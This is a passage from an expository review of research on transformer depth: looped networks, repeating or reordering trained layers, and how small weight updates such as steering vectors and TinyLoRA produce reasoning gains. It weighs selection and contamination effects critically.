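Following a chain of links is among the hardest problems in L, the class of problems a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory. If a fixed-depth transformer could follow chains of every length, TC⁰ would contain all of L. Complexity theorists generally believe it does not, but nobody has proved this, so the limit on transformers is conditional.

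*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that transformers can escape the limits of fixed depth if their depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. They can then determine whether two points in a network are connected and recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check.

Written steps are a less efficient substitute. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), a logarithmic number of them adds little. A number proportional to the input length is enough to recognize all regular languages, and a polynomial number lets the model solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. These last two results assume a small change to how the network rescales its vectors. A loop can do more than a written step because it updates every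 position at once, whereas a written step adds only one symbol to the text. A model that follows a chain of 1,024 links by writing one letter per link still has 1,014 links left after ten letters.

These theorems establish whether any setting of the weights can solve a problem at every length, but not whether training will find such a setting or whether a trained network uses the efficient method. Massoli and colleagues examined looped transformers that had memorised a set of links and learned to answer questions about chains of them. The intermediate stops became readable in chain order, as we would expect if the networks mostly followed the chain link by link rather than repeatedly doubling their distance. Even so, networks with a four-layer block reached 80% accuracy on 12-link chains within five or six loops.

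### Ordinary text

Predicting ordinary text requires both recall and inference. For this task, adding parameters is clearly better than adding loops, at least for the same amount of computation.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, estimated the exchange rate from 116 training runs. All their networks had an effective depth of 20. One kind had 20 separate layers. In the others, a middle block of eight, four or two layers ran two, four or eight times, between two ordinary layers at the start and two at the end. They then fitted a formula for the size of the unlooped network that would predict text equally well after the same amount of training data:

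effective parameters = N₁ + r^φ × N₂

Here N₁ is the number of parameters the network uses once, N₂ is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of repeats. Running a block again would be as good as adding a new one if φ were 1, and would not help if φ were 0. The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

Running a block four times is therefore worth 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 separate blocks. Each additional run adds less, so two runs are worth 1.4 blocks and eight are worth 2.6. A network with 410 million parameters and four loops predicts text about as well as an unlooped network with 580 million, but training it takes as much compute as training an unlooped network with a billion.

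The exchange rate depends on how the loops are trained and connected. When Schwethelm and colleagues used a common shortcut that sends the training signal only through the later loops, φ fell to 0.38. With richer connections between loops, it rose to 0.65. Other groups also find that separate layers predict text better than looped ones for the same computation. Saunshi and colleagues saw this in models with up to a billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues in Mamba networks. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026), which mainly studies loops added to already trained models, reports the same result for a 113-million-parameter network trained from scratch.

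Saunshi and colleagues found that their looped models were worse at predicting text and recalling facts than the 24-layer model that used as much computation, but came much closer to it on reasoning tests and sometimes beat it. Schwethelm and colleagues also found that unlooped networks were best at recalling facts at every budget, and that the gap generally widened with more loops. They could not confirm the result for reasoning. On mathematical word problems and simple reasoning tasks, no number of loops was consistently best, perhaps because the networks had too little training to do these tasks well. Most of the runs used under 10 billion tokens, compared with 250 billion in the experiments of Saunshi and colleagues.

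If looped networks mainly lack storage, adding more should improve recall in particular. Frey, Shomali and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026), using 12-layer networks of about 200 million parameters in which each layer could run up to three times and learned when to stop. They then added memory banks, tables of learned vectors that the layers can read from. The banks stay fixed after training, so they are parameters too, about 10 million of them. The mathematics score in the table measures how well a network predicts the text of the benchmark answers, in bits per byte (lower is better), not how many problems it could solve.

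| Network | Commonsense accuracy | Mathematics, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 47.7% | 2.163 |
| 12 layers with loops | 50.1% | 1.687 |
| 12 layers with loops and memory | 51.1% | 1.616 |
| 36 layers | 52.3% | 1.801 |
| 36 wider layers, to match the memory | 53.5% | 1.761 |

Looping helped most with mathematics, where the looped network outperformed one with three times as many layers. Separate layers helped more than looping on commonsense questions. The evidence on memory is weaker. The table shows the best of three versions, which differed only in how open the connection to the memory was at the start of training. The other two scored 47.2% and 48.1% on commonsense, lower than the looped network without memory. All three versions improved at mathematics, which we would not expect if extra storage helped only with recall.

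### Is knowledge in the parameters and reasoning in the depth?

Frey and colleagues describe the trade-off as between knowledge capacity, which requires unique parameters, and knowledge manipulation, which benefits from looping. The experiments show how much of a resource an ability requires, not where the ability is located, so they do not support the conclusion that knowledge resides in the parameters and reasoning in the depth.

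Like the toy network that follows links, the one-layer network that adds 32 numbers needs both its trained weights and repeated application. The procedure for adding is stored in the weights just as much as an invented person's birthday is. But the procedure takes up less space and the network can reuse it, so more parameters do little to improve the network's addition.

Recall can benefit from depth as well. Zhu and colleagues also trained a looped language model called Ouro, with 1.4 billion parameters and four loops, and tested it with one to eight loops without changing its weights. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, rose from 41% with one loop to 67% with four, then fell to 64% with eight. The questions that depended more on reasoning gained the most, but MMLU also tests a great deal of knowledge. The decline after the fourth loop suggests that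 the weights had adapted to a particular depth. A version of Ouro with further training in reasoning gained even more from extra loops, scoring 2% on a set of olympiad problems with one loop and 72% with four.

In many tasks, reasoning consists of recalling one fact after another. Massoli and colleagues showed this in a looped transformer that answered questions about ten-link chains using links it had memorised. Partway through a chain, they replaced the part of the state that encoded the current stop with the corresponding part from another chain, which started elsewhere but had the same links left to follow. The network then continued from the new stop and gave a different answer. When the replacement came from a chain that had reached the same stop by another route, the network kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases. The state therefore determined which fact the network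 looked up next, the weights supplied that fact, and a later layer or loop used the result for the next lookup.

A network can also use parameters in place of depth. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues used questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?", but with three relations instead of two. With 100 starting people and 20 kinds of relation at each step, there are 100 × 20³ = 800,000 questions. Answering them by following relations requires 6,000 facts, each naming one of 100 people, or about 40,000 bits in total. At 2 bits per parameter, 20,000 parameters are enough to store these facts, though the lookup procedure requires more. A network could instead memorise all 800,000 answers. This would take 5.3 million bits, or about 2.7 million parameters, but each question would require only one lookup.

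Zhu and colleagues could tell these strategies apart because they tested the networks on questions that had not appeared in training, so memorised answers were no use. Networks with more loops needed fewer training questions to learn the task. If the test had repeated the training questions, both strategies could have produced perfect scores, with one network relying on depth and the other on parameters.

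## What happens when trained layers are repeated, skipped or reordered?

The looped networks described so far had loops from the start of training, so their weights also differed from those of networks without loops. An experimenter can instead take a trained model and repeat, skip or reorder its layers without changing any weights. If the model then succeeds at a task it used to fail, the weights can't explain the difference.

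Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, found that Llama 2 models' scores fell gradually when some of the middle layers were skipped, shuffled or run in reverse order. The first and last few layers were much more sensitive. Replacing all the middle layers with copies of the central one did more damage than skipping them, so the middle layers are not interchangeable. Shuffling also hurt arithmetic and reasoning more than other tasks. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token.

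Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, suggest a reason for this tolerance. They compared shallow and deep models from the same family and found that states matched best at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model. The deeper model seems to spread much the same computation over more, smaller steps. If each middle layer makes only a small adjustment to the residual stream, skipping one should do little harm. Repeating one might also do little harm, and could conceivably help.

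### Ng's repeated block

In mid-2024 a model called RYS-XLarge reached first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-weight models on six benchmarks. Its developer made it by repeating some of the layers of an existing model, without doing any training himself, as he described in *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, March 2026).

Ng started from Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers. Each modified version runs from the first layer to layer j, jumps back to layer i, and continues to the end, so the block from i to j runs twice. There are 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 such blocks, or 3,241 configurations including the original. Ng scored them all on two small probes. One consisted of hard arithmetic questions that the model had to answer immediately, without writing out any working. The other asked how strongly the characters in a short dialogue felt various emotions. Both need only a few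 tokens per answer, which limited the compute needed for the search. Because the probes have so little in common, a block that improves both scores when repeated is unlikely to do so through a quirk of one format.

The winning configuration ran layers 45 to 51 twice. This raises the effective depth from 80 to 87 and the computation per token by about 9%. Ng applied the same change to another developer's fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B and submitted the result. These are the leaderboard's scores for the fine-tuned model before and after the change:

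| Benchmark | Before | After | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 | +17.7% |
| MATH, hardest level | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 | +8.2% |
| BBH (assorted reasoning puzzles) | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 | +2.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 | +2.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 | +0.3% |
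| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 | −2.0% |
| Average | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 | +2.6% |

The 17.7% gain on MuSR is relative to a low score. The leaderboard rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing scores zero, and the gain of 3.57 rescaled points corresponds to between 13 and 22 more correct answers out of 756, depending on which type of question improved. The gain on MATH is more convincing, at about 39 more problems solved out of 1,324. The model got worse on IFEval, so the extra pass is not a general improvement.

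Choosing one of 3,241 configurations supplies about 12 bits of information, too few to encode the answers to 39 mathematics problems, and Ng chose the block using his own probes, not the leaderboard's questions. The information behind the new answers must therefore have come from the weights and the questions. However, the experiment gives only one leaderboard result for one modified model, with no estimate of how much the scores would vary for other reasons.

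Ng found that repeating a single layer rarely helped, and concluded that a block of several layers works as a unit and has to run in full. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng (2026) applied the method to newer models and suggested that their middle layers may share a format that does not depend on the language of the text.

### Why plain repetition usually does harm

Other experimenters have mostly found that running a block again makes a model worse. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) took every possible block of consecutive layers in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and ran each one three times in a row. They tested each configuration on WinoGrande, where the model must decide what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Every configuration scored below the original model's 68.75%, and some fell almost to 50%, the score expected from guessing.

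Chen and colleagues ran a block of Qwen3-0.6B four times and lost 10.2 points on average over six tasks. The model's perplexity on one text-prediction test rose from about 13 to 1,054. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a reader as uncertain as the model is.)

In the closest parallel to Ng's experiment, Sukthanker and Cameron ran seven middle layers of Qwen3-8B twice. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 76.3% to 54.0%. Seven layers are 19% of that model's 36 but only 9% of the 80 in Ng's. If each layer changes the state less in deeper models, repeating seven would disturb it less in Ng's model. Ng also chose the best of 3,241 configurations. Either difference might explain the opposite results, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

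Chen and colleagues explain the harm by comparing a layer to one step of a numerical method. A transformer layer, or a block of layers g, takes in a state x and returns x plus an update. Call the update F:

F(x) = g(x) − x, so that g(x) = x + F(x)

Euler's method, a standard way to solve differential equations, has the same form. Suppose a state changes over time at the rate dx/dt = F(x). To estimate the state a short time h later, Euler's method assumes that the rate stays constant meanwhile:

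x(t + h) ≈ x(t) + h F(x(t))

With h = 1, the right-hand side is exactly g(x). One pass through the block can therefore be read as a single Euler step from time 0 to time 1. Running the block K times takes K full steps and ends at time K. To stay at time 1, each step should have length 1/K:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (1/K)(g(xₖ) − xₖ) = (1 − 1/K) xₖ + (1/K) g(xₖ)

In this damped update, the new state after each pass is a mixture of the old state and the block's output, with equal weights when K = 2.

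For a small example, let the state be a single number and let the block multiply it by 1.5, so that F(x) = x/2. From a starting state of 1:

| Procedure | States | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | 1 → 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Two full passes | 1 → 1.5 → 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Two damped passes | 1 → 1.25 → 1.5625 | 1.5625 |
| Exact solution at time 1 | | 1.6487 |

The last two passes in the table's second and third rows use the same weights and the same amount of computation but produce different states. The difference matters because training fitted the later layers to the states that one ordinary pass produces, here values near 1.5. A state of 1.5625 is close to what those layers normally receive, but 2.25 may be unlike anything that occurred in training.

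On this reading, a change to the graph helps or harms depending on where it sends the trajectory. Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny network whose state consists of two numbers, so they could plot where it ended up. Without repetition, the network's error was 0.015. Two full passes raised it to 2.88 and eight raised it to 335, as the states drifted out of the region that the last part of the network could use. With damping, the states stayed much closer to that region and the errors were 0.36 and 1.04, but the error after two damped passes was still 24 times as large as with no repetition.

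The comparison with a differential equation explains the harm better than it explains any benefit. Smaller steps come closer to the exact solution, 1.6487 in the example, but the later layers learned to work with the result of one big step. If solving the equation more accurately helped, better numerical methods should give better results. Chen and colleagues tried three on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and all scored 0.65 to 0.92 points below the simple damped update. They conclude that the repeated block does not behave like a smooth differential equation. Damping may work simply because it keeps the change small.

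In some models, the trajectory determines which weights are used. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token based on the token's current state. When a whole block runs again, that state has changed slightly, so the router can pick different experts. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this by running each layer several times before moving on to the next. On a school science test, Moonlight-16B's score fell 1.45 points when the whole block was repeated and rose 0.51 points when each layer was repeated in turn. Repeating layer by layer does not reliably help, though, since on another test a second mixture-of-experts model's score rose 1.00 point with the whole block repeated and fell 1.40 points with each layer repeated in turn.

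### How much do smaller steps help?

The benefit of damped repetition depends on how many layers it covers. Chen and colleagues varied this in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has 28 layers, taking two damped passes each time and averaging the scores over 16 tasks:

| Layers repeated | Which layers | Average score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 55.72 | +0.18 |
| 2 | 13–14 | 55.60 | +0.06 |
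| 3 | 13–15 | 55.75 | +0.21 |
| 4 | 12–15 | 56.09 | +0.55 |
| 6 | 11–16 | 54.72 | −0.82 |
| 12 | 8–19 | 54.91 | −0.63 |
| 28 | 0–27 | 27.81 | −27.73 |

Four layers did best, but only by a third of a point over three, and adding two more layers turned the gain into a loss. Differences this small are weak evidence on their own. The position of the best block is more consistent across studies. In seven of the nine models that Chen and colleagues compared, its centre was between 45% and 60% of the way through the network. Lys and colleagues found the best blocks at 40% to 60%, and Sukthanker and Cameron found the centre at about 47% in 26 searches. The centre of Ng's block is at 60%.

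Chen and colleagues report their largest improvement on MMLU-Pro, where three damped passes through layers 15 to 18 raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score by 2.64 points, from 57.14% to 59.79%. The size of the gain depended on the cache, which stores what attention needs from earlier tokens at each layer so that the software doesn't have to recompute them. The 2.64-point gain came from filling the cache using the state from before the repetition, so that the repetition changed the current token's state but later tokens attended to what an ordinary pass would have stored. Using the state from after the repetition reduced the gain to 1.00 point, and leaving the repeated layers out of the cache lowered the score by 8.86 points.

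Chen and colleagues searched about 720 settings across the 45 combinations of model and benchmark, or 16 per combination, and their individual results use different blocks and numbers of passes. They describe this search in their appendix but present the results as coming from one recipe without tuning for each benchmark. They count 27 combinations as gains, 12 as neutral and 6 as losses. They also report two blocks that raised the 16-task average by 1.33 and 0.92 points but lowered MMLU by 1.21 and 1.38 points, which shows how easily such a search can select noise.

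In a fairer test on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the block was chosen before anything was scored. The CommonsenseQA score rose by 1.14 points, most other reported gains were below 0.8, and the score on GPQA-Diamond, a small set of hard science questions, fell by 1.51.

Lys and colleagues kept the state close to its normal position in another way, by averaging the state from the ordinary pass with the states from the repeated ones. This raised the score in 10 of 12 comparisons across the two Gemma models they tested, usually by less than a point, but in only two of five comparisons for Llama 3 8B. The largest gain came from a variant that mixes the latest state with the original one, which raised Gemma 2 2B's score on primary-school word problems from 25.02% to 26.38%. This is the only improvement larger than the stated error of its score.

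A control experiment added random noise of the same size in place of the change that the repetition made. The noise improved 3 of the 12 Gemma scores, by at most 0.04 points. Individual gains are too small to prove much, but their pattern suggests that the direction in which the repeated layers move the state matters.

A model may tolerate repetition better if its training involved something similar. Some developers start with a shallow network and deepen it during training by copying its middle blocks. Each copy at first processes the output of a block with identical weights, though the copies' weights diverge as training continues. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) found that repeating the middle blocks of these models after training improved accuracy on some simple reasoning tasks, by up to a factor of two, even though the models had never run in a loop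 during training. How well a trained network responds to extra passes therefore depends partly on its weights.

### Comparison with an identically trained twin

Sukthanker and Cameron argue that outperforming the original model is too easy a test for a loop, because any extra training the looped model received may explain the improvement. They therefore compare each looped model with an otherwise identical model without a loop, trained on the same data, in the same order and for the same number of steps.

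Their experiment on Qwen3-8B involved no training, so the unmodified model served as the control. The loop raised layer passes per token from 36 to 45. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, rose from 89.4% to 91.4% (p = 0.06). If the loop made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 76.0% to 76.6% (p = 0.74). A loop of this kind improved GSM8K and MMLU-Pro scores in each of three repeated evaluations, so it may have a real but small effect on some tasks.

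They then trained Qwen3-8B briefly, with and without a similar loop, using a low-rank update and 33 million tokens. Before this training, the loop raised the model's GSM8K score from 88.7% to 92.0%. After training, both versions had improved, and their scores were within a point of each other on every benchmark.

We can apply the same interaction test here as in the toy network that followed links. The loop added 3.3 points without training and between −1 and 1 with it, so the interaction is between −4.3 and −2.3. Training and repetition largely substitute for each other here, whereas in the toy network they worked only together. A small change to the weights can produce much the same improvement as a change to the graph, and whichever comes second adds little.

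Sukthanker and Cameron also trained base models from the Qwen3.5 family to reason, with the loop in place throughout this stage. These loops repeat the block without damping, since the weights can adapt to it:

| Model | Training tokens | Twin | Looped | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 100 million | 44.2% | 48.3% | < 0.001 |
| 4B | 100 million | 82.7% | 82.3% | 0.55 |
| 9B | 100 million | 86.5% | 85.9% | 0.21 |
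| 4B | 400–464 million | 59.7% | 59.7% | 0.98 |
| 9B | 400–464 million | 67.6% | 66.3% | 0.16 |

The first three rows show average scores on GSM8K and MATH-500. The averages in the last two rows also include harder tests, GPQA-Diamond and two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

Only the smallest model gained. The larger ones had room to improve, since the 9B model beat the 4B model by more than 12 points on each year's AIME. The loop changed the 4B model's AIME results by half a point or less. Sukthanker and Cameron estimate that the 4B loop would need to add about 2.5 points overall to match the gain from using the same computation to run a larger model. The 95% interval for its actual effect is −1.1 to 1.1 points.

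Extra training designed to make the 4B model use its second pass did no better. Adding it after the model had learned to reason gave an accuracy of 51.0%, against 60.3% for the control, and each further pass lowered accuracy. Successful loops in other work were trained for much longer, typically on tens of billions of tokens or more, so these results are mainly evidence against adding a loop with little training.

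### Unfinished answers, post-training damage, computation and selection

Small reasoning models often repeat themselves until they run out of tokens, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. This explains part of the gain at 0.8B. The looped model finished 76% of its GSM8K answers, compared with 72% for the twin. A simple rule that cuts off the reasoning 512 tokens before the limit and makes the model answer was more effective than the loop:

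| 0.8B model | Twin | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| With the cut-off rule | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| With the rule and three times the training data | 60.1% | 64.1% |

The looped model stayed ahead when both models got the rule. On the GSM8K problems that both models finished, it answered 79.1% correctly and its twin 75.6%, so the loop does something besides helping the model finish. The evidence is narrower than the averages suggest, because with the rule and the original amount of training, the advantage appeared on GSM8K but not on MATH-500. It was also no longer significant at the default token limit in a run that reserved 1,024 tokens for the answer.

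Another possibility is that repetition repairs damage from post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. These stages tend to make models over-confident, assigning too much probability to their first choice. Sukthanker and Cameron found a loop that lowered the perplexity of Qwen3-1.7B by 17.1%, but spreading the unmodified model's probabilities more evenly lowered it by 27.4%. With the best amount of spreading for each model, the looped model's perplexity was 12.2% worse. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 59.2%, compared with 68.2% for the unmodified model.

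Over-confidence can mislead a search for good loops, but correcting it can't directly explain better answers when a model always picks its most likely token, as in Sukthanker and Cameron's main comparisons on GSM8K and MATH-500. Spreading the probabilities more evenly doesn't change the order of the tokens. Post-training might do other damage that a loop repairs, which would fit the Qwen3-8B result, where light training removed the loop's advantage. Ng also used a heavily fine-tuned model. But Chen and colleagues found a gain of 1.05 points on their 16 tasks for Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not been post-trained. On MMLU, the same loop added 0.34 points for the base model and 1.30 for the instruction-tuned version, but the two tests used different prompts. A more informative test would apply the same loop to a base model and its post-trained version under identical conditions.

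Repeating layers can help or harm a model with the same amount of extra computation, depending on which layers are repeated. Sukthanker and Cameron repeated a seven-layer block at 17 different positions in Qwen3-8B, each adding the same amount of computation. Repeating blocks that started in the first seven layers destroyed the model's abilities, while repeating those that started at layers 8 to 16 improved its average score. Later blocks made no difference or did harm. A damped loop applies layers more times but doesn't move the state much further than one ordinary pass, so its small gains are weak evidence that the model is carrying out additional reasoning steps. Such steps are a more plausible explanation for the gains from Ng's undamped repeat, which appeared on MATH and MuSR, where one would expect extra reasoning to help.

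Selection remains the hardest explanation to exclude, since all these studies searched many configurations. Ng reduced the problem by choosing configurations on separate probes, and Lys and colleagues chose their blocks on WinoGrande before testing them elsewhere. Sukthanker and Cameron used no benchmark answers. They scored 2,016 configurations of Qwen3-8B by how well each predicted held-out text, after correcting for over-confidence. Loops chosen by this score improved text prediction at every size from 1.7B to 32B parameters, but benchmark accuracy rose clearly at 8B, slightly at 32B, and not at 1.7B or 14B.

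Choosing one of 2,016 configurations adds at most 11 bits of information, so the gain at 8B suggests that the weights could already support a capability the ordinary graph did not bring out. The capability is modest, and using it takes extra computation. On MATH-500, the looped 8B model scores 76.6%, while Qwen3-14B scores 80.2% and takes about a third more time.

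## What changes in a model when it is trained to reason?

Reasoning training usually means reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It changes the weights and the token trajectory, which often gets longer, but not the layer graph.

The more useful questions about training a model to reason are how small a change to the weights is enough to produce the improvement, and how much of the trained model's ability the base model already had. There is little point in asking whether the improvement comes from the weights or the trajectory, because the new trajectory follows from the new weights.

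The test scores of base models can be misleading. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B solves 0.63% of GSM8K problems before it is trained to reason. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) gives 51.9% for the same model and benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B the two figures are 1.08% and 45.6%. The main reason is probably the marking. In the first paper, an answer counted only if the model put it in a box using a formatting command, while in the second, another language model judged the answers. A rise from 1% to 70% may therefore come largely from the model learning how to present an answer.

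### One trained vector per layer

Sinii and colleagues froze all the original weights and trained only one steering vector per layer, which the model adds to the residual stream at the end of that layer. Reinforcement learning sets the numbers in these vectors, instead of the usual averaging of activations. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 numbers in total. These are the results for the two models whose starting scores were not close to zero:

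| Model | Trained and tested on | Base | Trained vectors | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The steering vectors achieved 88% to 100% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the base model already has. This conclusion depends on their stated working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains. But later layers can respond to the same vector differently on every prompt. The vectors also hold up to 2.1 million bits at 16 bits per number, so their size doesn't rule out the possibility that they add something new.

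A follow-up experiment supports this with far less information. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the base model and the fully trained one. Because no layer comes after it, this vector can only make some tokens more likely and others less likely. It mainly made the model start its solution with the word "To".

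Adding "To" to the end of every prompt, without the vector, raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. This single token, which takes 18 bits to specify in a vocabulary of about 150,000, produced more than a third of the gain from full training. The first token matters so much because everything the model writes afterwards depends on it.

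For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the equivalent word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. Vectors at earlier layers did more than set the opening. A vector at Qwen's second-to-last layer worked mainly through the final MLP and sometimes replaced "solution" with "calculations", a change that may keep the model from finishing too soon.

The vectors' effect also depends on the weights around them. Vectors trained on a base model gave its instruction-tuned version 55% to 94% of the gain from that version's own vectors, but vectors trained on the instruction-tuned version gave the base model only 28% to 38% of the gain from its own. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

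### An update of 13 numbers

Even at rank 1, a low-rank update to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a method called TinyLoRA that can go down to a single number. It begins with the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix W, which describes the matrix as a set of input directions, the output directions they lead to, and the strength of each connection. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest connections and makes this change:

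W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ, where R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ

The matrices in the product act on the input from right to left. Vᵀ measures how much of the input lies along the two input directions, R mixes those two amounts, Σ multiplies them by the strengths, and U turns them into output. U, Σ and V come from the model, and each P is a 2 × 2 matrix of fixed random numbers, so training sets only the multipliers v₁ to vᵤ.

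With one direction instead of two, each P is a single number. If the connection has a strength of 10 and P is 0.7, setting v to 0.1 changes the strength to 10 × (1 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 10.7. TinyLoRA can strengthen or weaken what a matrix already does most strongly, and with two directions it can also mix the two, but it can't build an arbitrary new matrix.

The remaining saving comes from sharing. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adjustable matrices each, or 196 in all, so 196 numbers are enough to give every matrix its own multiplier. If each number serves a separate group of matrices, an update of 13 numbers leaves about 15 matrices to a group. Morris and colleagues trained such updates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on hard mathematics problems:

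| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

An update of 13 numbers gave 66% of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and an update of 196 gave 87%. The first and last rows come from another group's measurements, so small differences between rows mean little. The updates were less effective on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where 196 numbers gave 29% of the gain and 392 gave 70%.

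In a separate experiment with training on GSM8K, the same instruction-tuned model improved from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers and to 95% with 120. The starting score is 12 points lower than in the table, although the model and benchmark are the same, so the gain from 13 numbers is either 15 points or less than four, depending on which starting score we use.

At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers hold 208 bits. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the larger gain is about 198 more correct answers. That leaves roughly one bit for each additional answer, while specifying a whole number below 100 takes nearly seven. The update therefore can't contain the new answers, and neither can the random matrices, because their values don't depend on any mathematics problem. Nearly all the information behind the answers was already in the model and the questions.

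To be good evidence of a latent capability, the change must also add little computing. The updated model does the same work per token as before, though Morris and colleagues found that larger updates tended to produce longer solutions. Finding the numbers in the update can also take little computing. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) replaced reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new setting based on how many problems the model solved with the earlier ones. When the models were scored using their most likely token at each step, this search overtook the final result of reinforcement learning after about 2,000 written solutions, compared with the 101,000 that reinforcement learning used, on average over the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

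### Why did imitation need larger updates?

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning with the same number of trained parameters. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

The proposed explanation is that supervised training and reinforcement learning give the model different information. A written solution contains the steps that matter along with its author's wording, layout and choice of method, without marking which parts matter. Supervised training pushes the model to reproduce all of it. In reinforcement learning, each solution carries at most one useful bit, whether it was right. Features that make solutions succeed appear more often among the rewarded ones, while irrelevant variation averages out over many attempts. A tiny update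 can store the features that lead to success, but not the details of an author's style as well.

Methods other than reinforcement learning also work. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a teacher with reinforcement learning and an ordinary low-rank update. They then trained a TinyLoRA version of the same base model on its own solutions, using the teacher's token probabilities as the target. On mathematics, this gave about 10% higher training rewards than applying reinforcement learning directly to the tiny update. Together with the Bayesian search, this suggests that the important condition is learning from solutions the model wrote itself.

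Model size also matters. Morris and colleagues found that the smallest updates helped only the larger models, and that larger models needed fewer trained numbers to come close to full fine-tuning. They suggest that the knowledge is already in the parameters and only the style of the solution has to change, for instance by becoming longer. That would explain why small models, which have less knowledge to draw on, gained less, but the experiments don't test this directly.

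### Could the models have seen the test questions?

A 208-bit update is too small to contain the answers to a test, but it could help a model retrieve answers it memorised in pretraining. Counting bits therefore can't distinguish a latent ability to reason from a stored answer, because either would have been in the model before the update.

Qwen's gains may partly reflect problems it saw in pretraining. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and that Llama hardly improved with fewer than five. They mention earlier exposure to similar problems as a possible reason. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5 models could often complete MATH-500 problems from their opening part alone, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen them.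 Differences in architecture or in the rest of the pretraining data could also contribute to the gap between Qwen and Llama.

Kulkarni and colleagues made sure their training sets contained none of the MATH-500 or GSM8K test problems. This rules out a leak during fine-tuning but not during pretraining. A better check would compare the gains on older problems with the gains on equally difficult problems written after the base model's training data was collected.

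Zhu, Alur and Kang provide a mathematical guarantee against a related problem, that the update itself has merely memorised its training questions. Leaving out some smaller terms, it has this form:

accuracy on new questions ≥ accuracy on training questions − √(C × 0.693 / 2m)

Here C is the length of the update in bits and m is the number of training questions. Few updates can be written in C bits, so it is unlikely that any of them does well on many questions by accident.

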